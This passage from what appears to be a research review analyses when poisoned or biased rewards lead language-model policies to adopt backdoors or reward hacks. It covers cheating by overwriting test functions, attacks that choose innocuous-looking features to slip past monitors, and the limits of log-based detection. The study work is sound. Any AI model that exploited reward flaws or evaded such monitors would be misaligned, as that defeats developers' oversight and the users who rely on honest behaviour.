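The strength of the poison evidently had a large effect on when the backdoor emerged. With 4 per cent selected poison, the backdoor was near full strength by the second epoch. With 4 per cent random poison it grew until the fourth, and with 1 per cent random poison it stayed weak. At least 95 per cent of the training pairs were unpoisoned in every run, so clean gains should have flattened at about the same epoch in all of them. If the flattening had released the backdoor, its onset should also have come at about the same epoch in every run.

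This argument has two weak points. Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report clean quality by epoch, so the shared point of saturation is an assumption. DPO also isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the policy learns from fixed pairs instead of sampling its own answers. It trains on every poisoned example in every epoch, even if it would never have produced the harmful answer itself. Under PPO or GRPO, a rare feature may not be reinforced until it appears in a sample, which could cause a late onset that wouldn't occur under DPO.

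Some runs resemble late takeover. With 1 per cent random poison, for example, Gemma's score went from −0.4 to 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 over the four measurements. A slow start at a low dose is the simpler explanation for this run, because the same model with 4 per cent random poison had already reached 4.7 by the second epoch.

#### Is PPO harder to poison?

Pathmanathan and colleagues found PPO and DPO about equally vulnerable to randomly chosen poison: attacks on either needed roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the preference data. When the attacker selected which pairs to poison, 0.5 per cent was enough against DPO, but a comparable selection did not help against PPO. Rando and Tramèr had simulated an attacker who poisons only the most harmful conversations. At 3 per cent, this lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs to 29 per cent, about as low as random poisoning did at 5 per cent. According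 to Pathmanathan and colleagues, this strategy did not make the attack on the policy more efficient.

They suspect that PPO's two training stages protect it. Rando and Tramèr describe a related obstacle, which is that the attacker can't choose what the policy writes during reinforcement learning. DPO doesn't have this obstacle, and the supervised stage in *Best-of-Venom* removed much of it by teaching the policy to mention the target before reinforcement learning began.

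Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a weaker KL penalty made the backdoor stronger, as the toy model predicts.

More recent attacks make dormancy harder to check. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) use DPO to plant a backdoor that responds to a class of prompts, violent requests from angry users, rather than to a fixed string. They used GPT-4.1 to generate more than 5,000 angry phrases for the attack, and they tested whether the backdoor extends to phrases the policy never saw in training. To track such a backdoor across checkpoints, a developer would have to sample the right kind of prompt without knowing which kind that is.

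### Saturation without takeover, and takeover without saturation

Two further experiments did not poison preference comparisons, but they separate whether the policy already has the feature from whether the clean reward is still rising. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained policies with a reward that favoured one unusual behaviour. A policy that never sampled the behaviour levelled off at a reward of 0.94 and stayed there. A policy that had been told about the behaviour beforehand was using it 88 per cent of the time within 500 steps.

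The uninformed policy's reward had flattened, and it could still have gained more from the loophole. If poisoned features take over once clean gains flatten, it should have started exploiting the loophole. It did not, because an update can only reinforce behaviour the policy samples, so flat reward is not sufficient for a takeover. The informed policy presumably sampled the behaviour early on, which was enough for it to learn the exploit quickly. An attacker who can poison both the supervised data and the reward, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did, has a similar advantage.

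*Malice in Agentland* (2025) applied GRPO on clean tasks to an agent that already had a backdoor. The agent's success rate rose from 35.4 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the backdoor still worked about 99.7 per cent of the time. The backdoor therefore almost always worked even while the agent was improving and had plenty of room to improve.

Because the tasks were clean, the training presumably gave the backdoor neither a bonus nor a penalty. In the toy model, a feature with a bonus of zero keeps its starting log-odds, however much quality improves. We can therefore learn little from this result about when a poisoned reward would make a feature spread, but it shows that a model can improve without losing a planted behaviour that the training prompts never trigger.

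None of the experiments on poisoned preferences combines a feature that is rare but present at the start, a reward that favors it throughout training, and a clean score measured at every checkpoint. Experiments with biases written directly into a judge come closer.

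## When did policies start to exploit errors planted directly in the reward?

Policies began to exploit planted errors between steps 68 and 478 of training in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two. These results come from CHERRL, a testbed in which Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the RLHFPoison attack) planted known biases in a language-model judge. CHERRL is closer to a controlled test of late takeover than any of the poisoning experiments because it logs the clean reward and the bonus from the planted bias separately throughout training.

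The policy, Qwen3-4B, is a four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on either VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, or HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. The clean reward was a score from 0 to 1 that a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each answer using a rubric of criteria for that prompt. A second copy of Qwen3.5-27B checked each answer for the planted feature, which earned the 0.5-point bonus.

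The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. On VerInstruct, the policy learned to fill its answers with "empower" and related words. On HealthBench, the favoured wording was a closing line such as "feel free to ask". Self-praise was usually a postscript saying that the answer met the request, and the layout had three parts.

### How the study dates an onset

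Wang and colleagues formally define hacking as a rise in the average bias bonus while the average true reward is flat or falling, but they dated onsets with a rule that ignores the slope of clean reward. Using the formal definition would have made late takeover partly true by definition, because no onset could have been recorded while clean reward was rising.

Under that rule, onset is the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass their thresholds. One is the average gap between proxy and clean reward, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The other is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature, with thresholds of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. The researchers tried all 12 combinations and took the most common step as the onset, with the earliest and latest as its range.

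With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16 per cent of all answers already have the feature. A feature could spread from 0.1 to 15 per cent of answers without counting as an onset. These dates therefore mark when exploitation became common, and they can't show that a feature was dormant before then.

Under this rule, the recorded onset also depends slightly on clean progress. An answer counts as high-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99, and the researchers ignore any step with fewer than 20 such answers. An answer with the feature qualifies with a clean score of only 0.49, while an answer without it needs 0.99. If most answers are poor, too few may qualify for the rule to record an onset, even if the feature is spreading.

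| Dataset and feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

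The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers early in training. The final scores come from IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and from HealthBench for the others. The policies never adopted blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench. In every run in the table except the VerInstruct layout run, the rate of the planted behaviour rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of onset.

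### Had clean reward already flattened?

Wang and colleagues report when exploitation began but not when clean reward stopped rising. They describe the proxy reward continuing to climb after a certain step while the clean reward "degrades or plateaus". This could mean either that the clean reward flattened because the feature was spreading or that it had flattened earlier and stayed flat.

Comparing runs on the same dataset gives better evidence. While a feature is rare, its bonus barely affects training, so the three HealthBench policies should have improved at about the same pace and run out of clean gains at about the same step. But blessing phrases had taken hold by step 68, while self-praise took until step 460. If clean gains ended before step 68, self-praise still took almost 400 steps longer to become common than blessing phrases. If they ended after step 460, both features spread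 while the policy was still improving. If they ended in between, blessing phrases spread before the flattening and self-praise after it. The end of clean gains therefore can't have determined when both features took hold, although it could have influenced either.

The same holds on VerInstruct, where onsets ranged from step 116 to step 478. The run that rewarded "empower" lasted 631 steps, so exploitation was common before a fifth of the training was over. The main weakness of this comparison is that each setting appears to have been run only once, and Deng and colleagues found that onset can vary between runs of the same set-up.

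The final scores suggest that exploitation itself reduced clean quality. Without a planted bonus, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessing phrases, the policy finished at only 43.2. The self-praise run had 460 steps before exploitation became common, yet it finished at 36.1, well below its starting score. On VerInstruct, training without a bonus raised the IFBench score only from 31.7 to 33.3, and all three policies that exploited a bonus ended below 31.7. These scores come from the end of training, so they can't show whether clean reward had stopped rising before exploitation began.

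The losses were less consistent on more general tests. The VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model shares some of the planted preferences.

The clean judge also has its own biases, since "clean" here means only that the researchers added no bonus to its score. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 points on average. An error of that size could move the apparent saturation point if it changed during training.

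#### A growth curve for one feature

Wang and colleagues report that, in the HealthBench run that rewarded specific words, the feature reached 20 per cent of high-scoring answers at step 93, 40 per cent at step 103 and 60 per cent at step 111. The odds grew by about 10 per cent per step in both intervals, which matches the steady growth in log-odds that the toy model predicts.

The feature probably did not grow by 10 per cent per step from the start. At that rate, it would have begun in about one answer in 40,000 and, with 256 answers per step, appeared about once in the first 30 steps. But Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.78 from those steps, which requires the feature to have appeared several times, in good answers and bad ones. So it was probably more common at the beginning and grew more slowly at first.

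If poisoned features take over late, exploitation should grow slowly at first and then faster, but the ordinary gradient produces the same pattern even without clean progress. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards could also produce this pattern, and its effect does depend on clean progress. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same exploitation curve from a policy that had already mastered the task.

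### Why some features spread sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the onsets by how strongly each feature was associated with success early in training. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. For answers from the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio by dividing the odds that a successful answer contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If 2 per cent of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 1.1 per cent of successful ones do.

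Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. With only three runs per dataset, this ordering would appear in both by chance about one time in 36. The researchers suggest that a policy reinforces a feature along with good answers if the two tend to occur together, and that a feature more common in bad answers is not reinforced in this way.

This suggests how saturation could matter. While answers vary in quality, those with a feature that is more common in bad answers earn less clean reward on average, which cancels part of the feature's bonus. Once nearly all answers are good, that difference disappears and the feature should spread faster.

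But the handicap is too small to explain the delays. An odds ratio of 0.53 can put the success rate of answers with the feature at most 16 percentage points below that of other answers. Even if success is worth a full point, the most the scale allows, the feature keeps at least 0.34 points of its original 0.5-point advantage. In the toy model, it would take at most about 1.5 times as long to spread as a feature with no link to quality. Self-praise took 4.1 times as long as the favoured words on VerInstruct and 6.8 times as long as blessing phrases on HealthBench. Starting prevalence probably explains much of the rest, but Wang and colleagues don't tabulate it.

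#### Changing the size of the bonus

The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0:

| Bonus | HealthBench words: onset | Odds ratio | VerInstruct layout: onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 316 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 301 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 262 | 0.95 |

They conclude that the link between odds ratio and onset holds at every bonus size, but these figures don't support that. At bonus sizes of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout had the higher odds ratio but a much later onset. This comparison is rough because the runs come from different datasets. The odds ratio also varied between runs by about as much as it differed between the two features.

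In both runs, exploitation began earlier when the bonus was larger. The rule used to date onset may explain some of this, since the feature must appear in 27 per cent of answers to produce a gap of 0.08 when the bonus is 0.3, but in only 8 per cent when it is 1.0. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the thresholds. The feature's share of high-scoring answers is a more direct measure. On HealthBench, the favoured words reached a 20 per cent share at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0.

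The toy model predicts that doubling the bonus halves the wait, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 shortened the wait by only 14 per cent. This could be because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the size of the bonus matter less.

On VerInstruct, the layout spread at almost the same speed with all three bonuses, reaching 20 per cent at about step 170 and 30 per cent at about step 311. Wang and colleagues think the layout was hard for the policy to produce. They asked the untrained model directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the favoured words every time, blessing phrases 98.7 per cent of the time and self-praise 95 per cent, but the layout only 66 per cent. A poisoned feature could therefore look dormant because the policy is still learning to produce it, and this delay would be unrelated to clean gains.

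### Exploiting mistakes that nobody planted

Judges also make mistakes that nobody planted, and a policy can exploit these from early in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in others. A panel of three frontier models scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

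Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. The training reward climbed throughout, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

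The policy was therefore already earning a lot of undeserved credit at the first measurement. On HealthBench, which was built without the judge or the panel, the medical policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Exploitation was not dormant in these runs, but the errors were numerous and many were probably easy to exploit from the start, unlike a rare brand mention.

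The undeserved share of new credits can rise even if exploitation does not speed up once clean gains run out, because the share also rises when the policy earns fewer deserved credits. For example, if the policy gains 39 undeserved and 61 deserved credits in one 25-step window, and 39 undeserved and 21 deserved credits in a later one, the share rises from 39 to 65 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues do report that the number of undeserved credits grew, so the rising share probably reflects both slower clean progress and more exploitation.

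They also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29 per cent it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. These proportions barely changed during training. If one kind of mistake had taken over once the panel's score levelled off, its share would have risen.

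Whether clean reward has flattened can also depend on how answers are graded. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. A developer who used the rubric score as the clean reward would see the policy improve during training, even though it got worse by the panel's judgement of overall quality.

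Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy per configuration. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of the medical policy's new credits that were undeserved again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Easier problems and longer training

If policies turn to exploits once clean reward gains flatten, a policy that starts closer to mastering its task should exploit earlier, but a coding experiment found the opposite. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems with a loophole that let the policy pass without solving anything by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The study is mainly about monitors that penalize cheating, but it also includes runs without a monitor.

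The researchers compared a hard set of problems, of which the untrained model solved 20 per cent, with an easy set, of which it solved 49 per cent. They trained ten policies on each set. All ten learned to cheat on the hard set, but only six did on the easy one. Cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average on the easy set.

One reason for this is that, with a pass/fail checker, cheating earns a smaller advantage as more answers pass honestly. GRPO compares the answers to one problem with each other, and Wong and colleagues sampled 16 per problem. If three are correct and one cheats, the cheating answer's normalized advantage is +1.73. If eight are correct and one cheats, it falls to +0.88, because passing is less unusual. An added bonus, like the one in CHERRL, wouldn't weaken as correct answers became more common, so the result may not carry over to a reward model that gives extra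 reward for brand praise.

Some of the 70-step delay may come from how Wong and colleagues defined onset. They counted a policy as hacking once its cheating answers outnumbered its correct ones, so a policy that solves more problems has to cheat more to meet the definition. The definition is less likely to explain why four policies never met it.

The researchers then tested whether those four would start cheating if they trained for longer. They extended all ten runs on the easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the rates of cheating and of correct solutions barely changed. Under the late-takeover account, the extra 400 steps should have been an ideal time for exploitation to spread, since the policies were no longer improving and the loophole was still open. But the policies that hadn't adopted the loophole by step 400 still hadn't by step 800. The comparison uses test results from only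 those two steps, so a temporary rise in between would not show up.

### Abrupt shifts across model sizes

An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), found sudden takeovers as model size increased, which is not evidence about their timing during training. The study built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings (road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. As the networks grew, true reward eventually fell for five of the nine rewards, and for four of those five the fall was abrupt.

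In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disruption. Above a certain size, networks instead stopped the car on the ramp, which kept other traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

Each point on such a curve is a separate training run, so an abrupt change between network sizes doesn't show an abrupt change within a run. A large network may have been stopping the car since early in training. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training only in the Atari game, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. True reward rose with the proxy for a while, then fell as training continued. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models, and in both cases it is unclear when exploitation began.

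### From a planted bias to poisoned preferences

CHERRL gives the full bonus to any answer in which the second judge detects the feature. A poisoned reward model learns the bonus from examples and may apply it unevenly, which could be why several of Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks on Reddit data failed. Exploitation should therefore start sooner and more predictably in CHERRL than with a poisoned reward model that gives the same average bonus.

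Wang and colleagues planted their biases only in the reward, so the policy had to find the features in its own samples. An attacker who also poisons the supervised training data, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did, could shorten that search or make it unnecessary.

Poisoning can also do more to a reward model than add a bonus, as the flipped labels in *SAFER* did, and it may then be unclear how much of a fall in quality comes from the planted feature. CHERRL's bonuses all apply without a trigger, so predicting when policies start to exploit triggered poison would require adjusting for how often the trigger appears in the training prompts.

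## Can a takeover be predicted or detected from training records?

Developers can sometimes predict or detect a takeover from training records, but only if they know something about good answers that the reward doesn't supply. Wang and colleagues could date the onsets in their runs because they had planted the features and knew what to count. A developer whose data someone else has poisoned has only a log of prompts, sampled responses and proxy rewards. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from such a log alone whether the reward contains an error.

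### Why the log can't settle it

Suppose a prompt asks for a city on the Danube, and a faulty checker accepts both Vienna and Zagreb, which is on the Sava. The policy answers "Vienna" 700 times and "Zagreb" 300 times, and the log records 1,000 passes. The log would be the same if both cities were on the Danube, or if only Zagreb were, so telling these cases apart requires information from outside the log, such as a map.

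Moya and colleagues extend this to whole training runs. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer, and they let the log contain everything that training produces, including the policy's parameters and gradients. They compare two runs that differ only in which accepted answers are really correct. Both runs start from the same policy, so the same random choices lead to the same response, verdict and update. Their logs therefore match after the first step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

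Proposition 4.1 therefore implies that no monitor that reads only the log can distinguish a run with accepted errors from a matching run without any. If such a monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the runs with errors, it also raises one in 90 per cent of the matching runs without them.

Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to identify them. A monitor that marks "Zagreb" as the error is right on the real map but would be wrong on a map where the two cities had swapped places. By Proposition 4.2, for every accepted answer there is some possible truth under which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time.

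Proposition 4.3 shows that no rule for correcting the policy from the log can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers, because moving probability from "Zagreb" to "Vienna" removes errors on one map and correct answers on the other. Penalties that hold the policy near a fixed reference policy have the same weakness. In an example from Moya and colleagues, one of two accepted responses is right and the other is wrong, and the policy initially favours the right one more strongly than the reference does. A penalty that pulls the policy back to the reference's ratio then makes errors more common.

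The propositions are about a pass/fail checker, but the step-by-step argument assumes only that training never uses the hidden standard, so it should also apply to a poisoned reward model. For example, a run that rewards praise for Coca-Cola would produce the same log whether the reward model was poisoned or the developers wanted the praise.

The log can be used to bound how far the share of responses that are accepted errors has moved. Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that this share can't move more than √(K/2) from its starting value, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. The bound is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it rules nothing out. In the earlier example with Gao and colleagues' formula, clean reward peaked at 7.4 nats, so the bound would have become useless long before saturation. It also helps only a developer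 who knows how common accepted errors were at the start.

These are limits on guarantees, and a monitor can still succeed if it has information that rules out some of the possibilities. The most direct way to get that information is to check a random sample of accepted answers against the real standard. If 2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, 150 checks will find at least one error with 95 per cent probability. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, it takes about 3,000 checks for the same probability. Brand praise is harder to catch this way, because a single answer that recommends Coca-Cola for a picnic doesn't look like an error, and the problem is how often the policy recommends it.

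Researchers have tried several other sources of information. They tested only one of the methods below, an agent that reads logs, on biases planted in a judge's score. They tested the others on loopholes in code graders. None of the experiments used a reward model trained on poisoned comparisons.

### Forecasting onset from other runs

Deng and colleagues fit a simulator, SimHack, to earlier runs in which hidden tests had sorted every answer into correct, hacking or other. Before a new policy is trained, SimHack predicts when at least half of that policy's answers will be hacks.

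For each training prompt, SimHack tracks the probability of each kind of answer. It gets the starting probabilities by sampling the policy before reinforcement learning. In one environment, this meant 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems. At each simulated step, SimHack randomly samples answers to the prompts that the planned run would use, based on the current probabilities. It scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and then adjusts the log-odds of correct and hacking answers. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can also raise the rate of hacking on others, and SimHack estimates the strength of these spillovers from the earlier runs.

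Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset in eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. They simulated each set-up 100 times and compared the results with ten real runs. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across the eight set-ups was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

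As a benchmark, the researchers used five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of the other five, with an average error of 23.5 per cent. This comparison makes the simulator look better than it should, because splitting a fixed set of ten runs exaggerates the difference between the halves. When the late runs fall into one half, the early ones fall into the other. One set-up with a low learning rate had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because its runs rarely reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the last step. Without that set-up, the average error is 12.9 per cent for the simulator and 26.9 per cent for the benchmark.

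#### Why starting prevalence isn't enough

The toy model leaves out much of what affected onset in Deng and colleagues' runs. Starting prevalence alone didn't determine onset. Changing the learning rate, prompt order or number of answers per prompt shifted it even when the initial policy was the same.

In SimHack, as in the toy model, a behaviour's log-odds equal their starting value plus an amount that training adds. That amount grows at a constant rate in the toy model, but in SimHack it depends on which prompts come up, what the policy happens to sample and how much one prompt affects another.

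An average hacking rate also doesn't show how hacks are distributed across prompts, which affects whether GRPO can reinforce them. Suppose two policies each hack in 1 per cent of attempts, with 16 attempts per prompt. The first hacks at the same rate on every prompt, so about 15 per cent of its groups contain a hack that GRPO can reinforce. The second always hacks on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Every attempt in that prompt's group passes, so GRPO makes no update from it, and only the first policy can readily learn to hack more.

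Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other prompt orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in the run, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks. A late takeover would then occur because the schedule makes honest success scarce, not because the policy has run out of room to improve.

They also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before it began was slightly higher.

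SimHack can't predict takeover by a poisoned feature that nobody has identified, because it relies on earlier runs that someone has to label. A developer who suspected a particular feature could plant it in the reward used to train a small model, record a few runs and predict when the feature would take over in a larger model. Ten of these small runs would take about 133 GPU-hours by the researchers' figures, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model.

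### Questioning the policy before it hacks

A policy may learn how to cheat before it cheats often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this in models trained with GRPO on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, and the clean reward came from a complete suite. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete suite and less than 10 per cent on the complete one.

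At each checkpoint, the researchers showed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same set of solutions and asked it three questions about each: whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and, if the solution was wrong, how it got past them. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The combined probe score is the share of known hacks for which all three replies earned at least 4. The researchers call the ability it measures PRIME, after the paper's title.

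| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model judges whether solutions are correct | 27 |
| Model predicts what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Clean pass rate peaks, at 49% | about 100 |
| Model explains how hacks get past the tests | 103 |
| Combined probe score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Hack rate reaches 25% and stays there | 164 |

The combined score improved predictions based on the current hack rate. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of answers were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent if the probe score was low and 37 per cent if it was high. The model's written reasoning was a poorer guide, since it omitted about a third of the understanding of loopholes that the model showed when asked directly.

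The 40-step warning depends on the researchers' choice of thresholds, 0.35 on one scale and 0.25 on another. They call the first merely descriptive, but they report the same order of events for nearby values. The clean pass rate peaked about 24 steps before the probe score crossed its threshold. A developer needs the complete tests to assemble the known hacks for the probe, so they could instead run those tests on the policy's own answers and look for the peak, although a peak becomes obvious only some time after it has passed.

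Hacking became common after the clean pass rate had peaked, which resembles late takeover. But solutions that passed the incomplete tests and only some of the complete ones had become more common before outright hacking took over, so the policy was already drifting towards what the incomplete tests rewarded. The researchers didn't vary how much room the policy had for honest improvement, so the runs don't establish whether reaching the peak caused the hacking.

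#### A clean log that hides a learned hack

The probe was most useful after the researchers changed the reward. At about step 180, when 40 per cent of answers were hacks, they switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. The hack rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, while the probe score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the incomplete tests, and hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

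Answers logged at the end of the clean phase would have looked reassuring, but the probe showed that the model still understood the loopholes. The speed at which hacking returned is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems. The log-odds of hacking must rise by 2.4 for the rate to go from 3 to 25 per cent, but by 8.1 for it to go from one in 10,000 to 25 per cent. The toy model would therefore predict a much faster second onset if only one in 10,000 answers had been hacks at the start.

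It is unclear whether such a probe would work for a poisoned preference. A coding model can learn that the tests check too little, and questioning it can reveal this. But a policy rewarded for mentioning Coca-Cola might mention it more often without representing the reward as mistaken, so the questions would have nothing to uncover.

### Estimating hacks too rare to sample

EleutherAI tried to measure cheating while it was still too rare to appear in ordinary samples, which is the range the dormancy claim concerns. Its researchers studied the model they had fine-tuned directly on cheating answers. They used importance sampling, which draws examples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference between that distribution and the original.

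To get such examples, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the starting model on cheating solutions, had it write out its reasoning, and gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study. If the model under study went on to cheat, they weighted the result by the probability that it would have written that opening, divided by the probability that the second copy would have. The average of these weighted results estimates how often the model under study cheats without being given an opening.

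The estimate is accurate only if the borrowed openings include the ones most cheating starts from. Suppose a model opens one attempt in a million with an openly cheating plan, which it always follows. It also opens one attempt in ten with an innocent plan, which leads to a cheat once in a thousand times. The real rate of cheating is about one in 10,000, but a sampler that supplies only openly cheating plans would give an estimate of one in a million.

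| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimate was between 100 and 100,000 times too low at the first three checkpoints, and at checkpoint 76 it was an impossible 140 per cent. Between checkpoints 6 and 15 it fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that cheating was disappearing.

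The researchers found that 62.5 per cent of the cheats at checkpoint 15 came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7 per cent at checkpoint 44. The cheating looked accidental early on and became deliberate later, which is why openings full of cheating plans missed most of the early cheats. This fits with Beigi and colleagues' results, which dated hacking only once it was sustained at a rate of 25 per cent. Occasional accidental hacks could have come well before the model could explain them.

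The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of cheating would exceed 10 per cent in which models. The trend almost perfectly separated the 6 cases that did from the 10 that didn't, and the separation was perfect with a little more data. The researchers consider this test too easy because most of the negative cases came from models they had never trained to cheat. They also didn't try the method during reinforcement learning.

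For a fixed brand name, a developer who knew which name to look for could probably do better. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a program could add up the probability of "Coca-Cola" at each point in a few thousand ordinary answers, even if the policy never wrote it.

### An agent that reads the log

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads training logs and relies on the model's own standard for a good answer. They tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias. The agent saw each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It could read samples, run statistics and write its own analysis code. In its successful searches, it compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down the step at which the change began.

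| Run | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | 90 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 110 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | No alarm |

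The log-reading agent's dates were off by 20 steps on average, and by 16 or fewer in every run except the layout run. In that run the layout spread gradually, and the agent's date still fell within the reference range of 301 to 443. The general coding agent, Claude Code running an Opus model, was off by 46 steps on average. The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing steps, and missed half the runs. Adding the proxy score to what it read didn't help.

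These errors don't show how late a live monitor would detect the feature, because the agent worked on finished logs. It could look at the end of training, where the feature was obvious, and search backwards. When the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run. A monitor at step 91 would have no later answers to compare. The reference onsets also come late, so even an agent that matched them exactly would be finding a feature that was already common.

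The test also included no runs without hacking, so it can't give a false-alarm rate. This matters more than usual because, under Proposition 4.1, a monitor with no outside knowledge raises as many false alarms as true ones. The runs without a planted bonus, and the two runs where the policy never adopted the bias, could have served as controls.

The agent was better at dating a change than at explaining it. It dated the onset of blessing phrases 7 steps late, but attributed the change to padding with comments about the answer itself. With a different language model, it dated self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but called it a formatting template. A developer could act on the date, but would need a better explanation to find the corrupted data. An attacker could also choose a feature that a language model would classify as normal, such as the polite closing line "feel free to ask",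 which could be detected only by its sudden spread.

The reward model's internal representations of responses can also provide a signal. Beigi and colleagues mention InfoRM, a reward model that Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024, which flags overoptimization when these representations show unusual patterns. This should work best when the policy drifts into text unlike anything the reward model has seen, which Gao and colleagues mainly suspected of causing the fall in clean reward. A poisoned feature may not look unusual, because the attacker put examples of it into the reward model's training data.

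### Triggered poison

Poison that depends on a trigger may be undetectable in a log of ordinary prompts. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the policy never receives the bonus. In the simple additive model, training then produces the same log as it would with an uncorrupted reward model.

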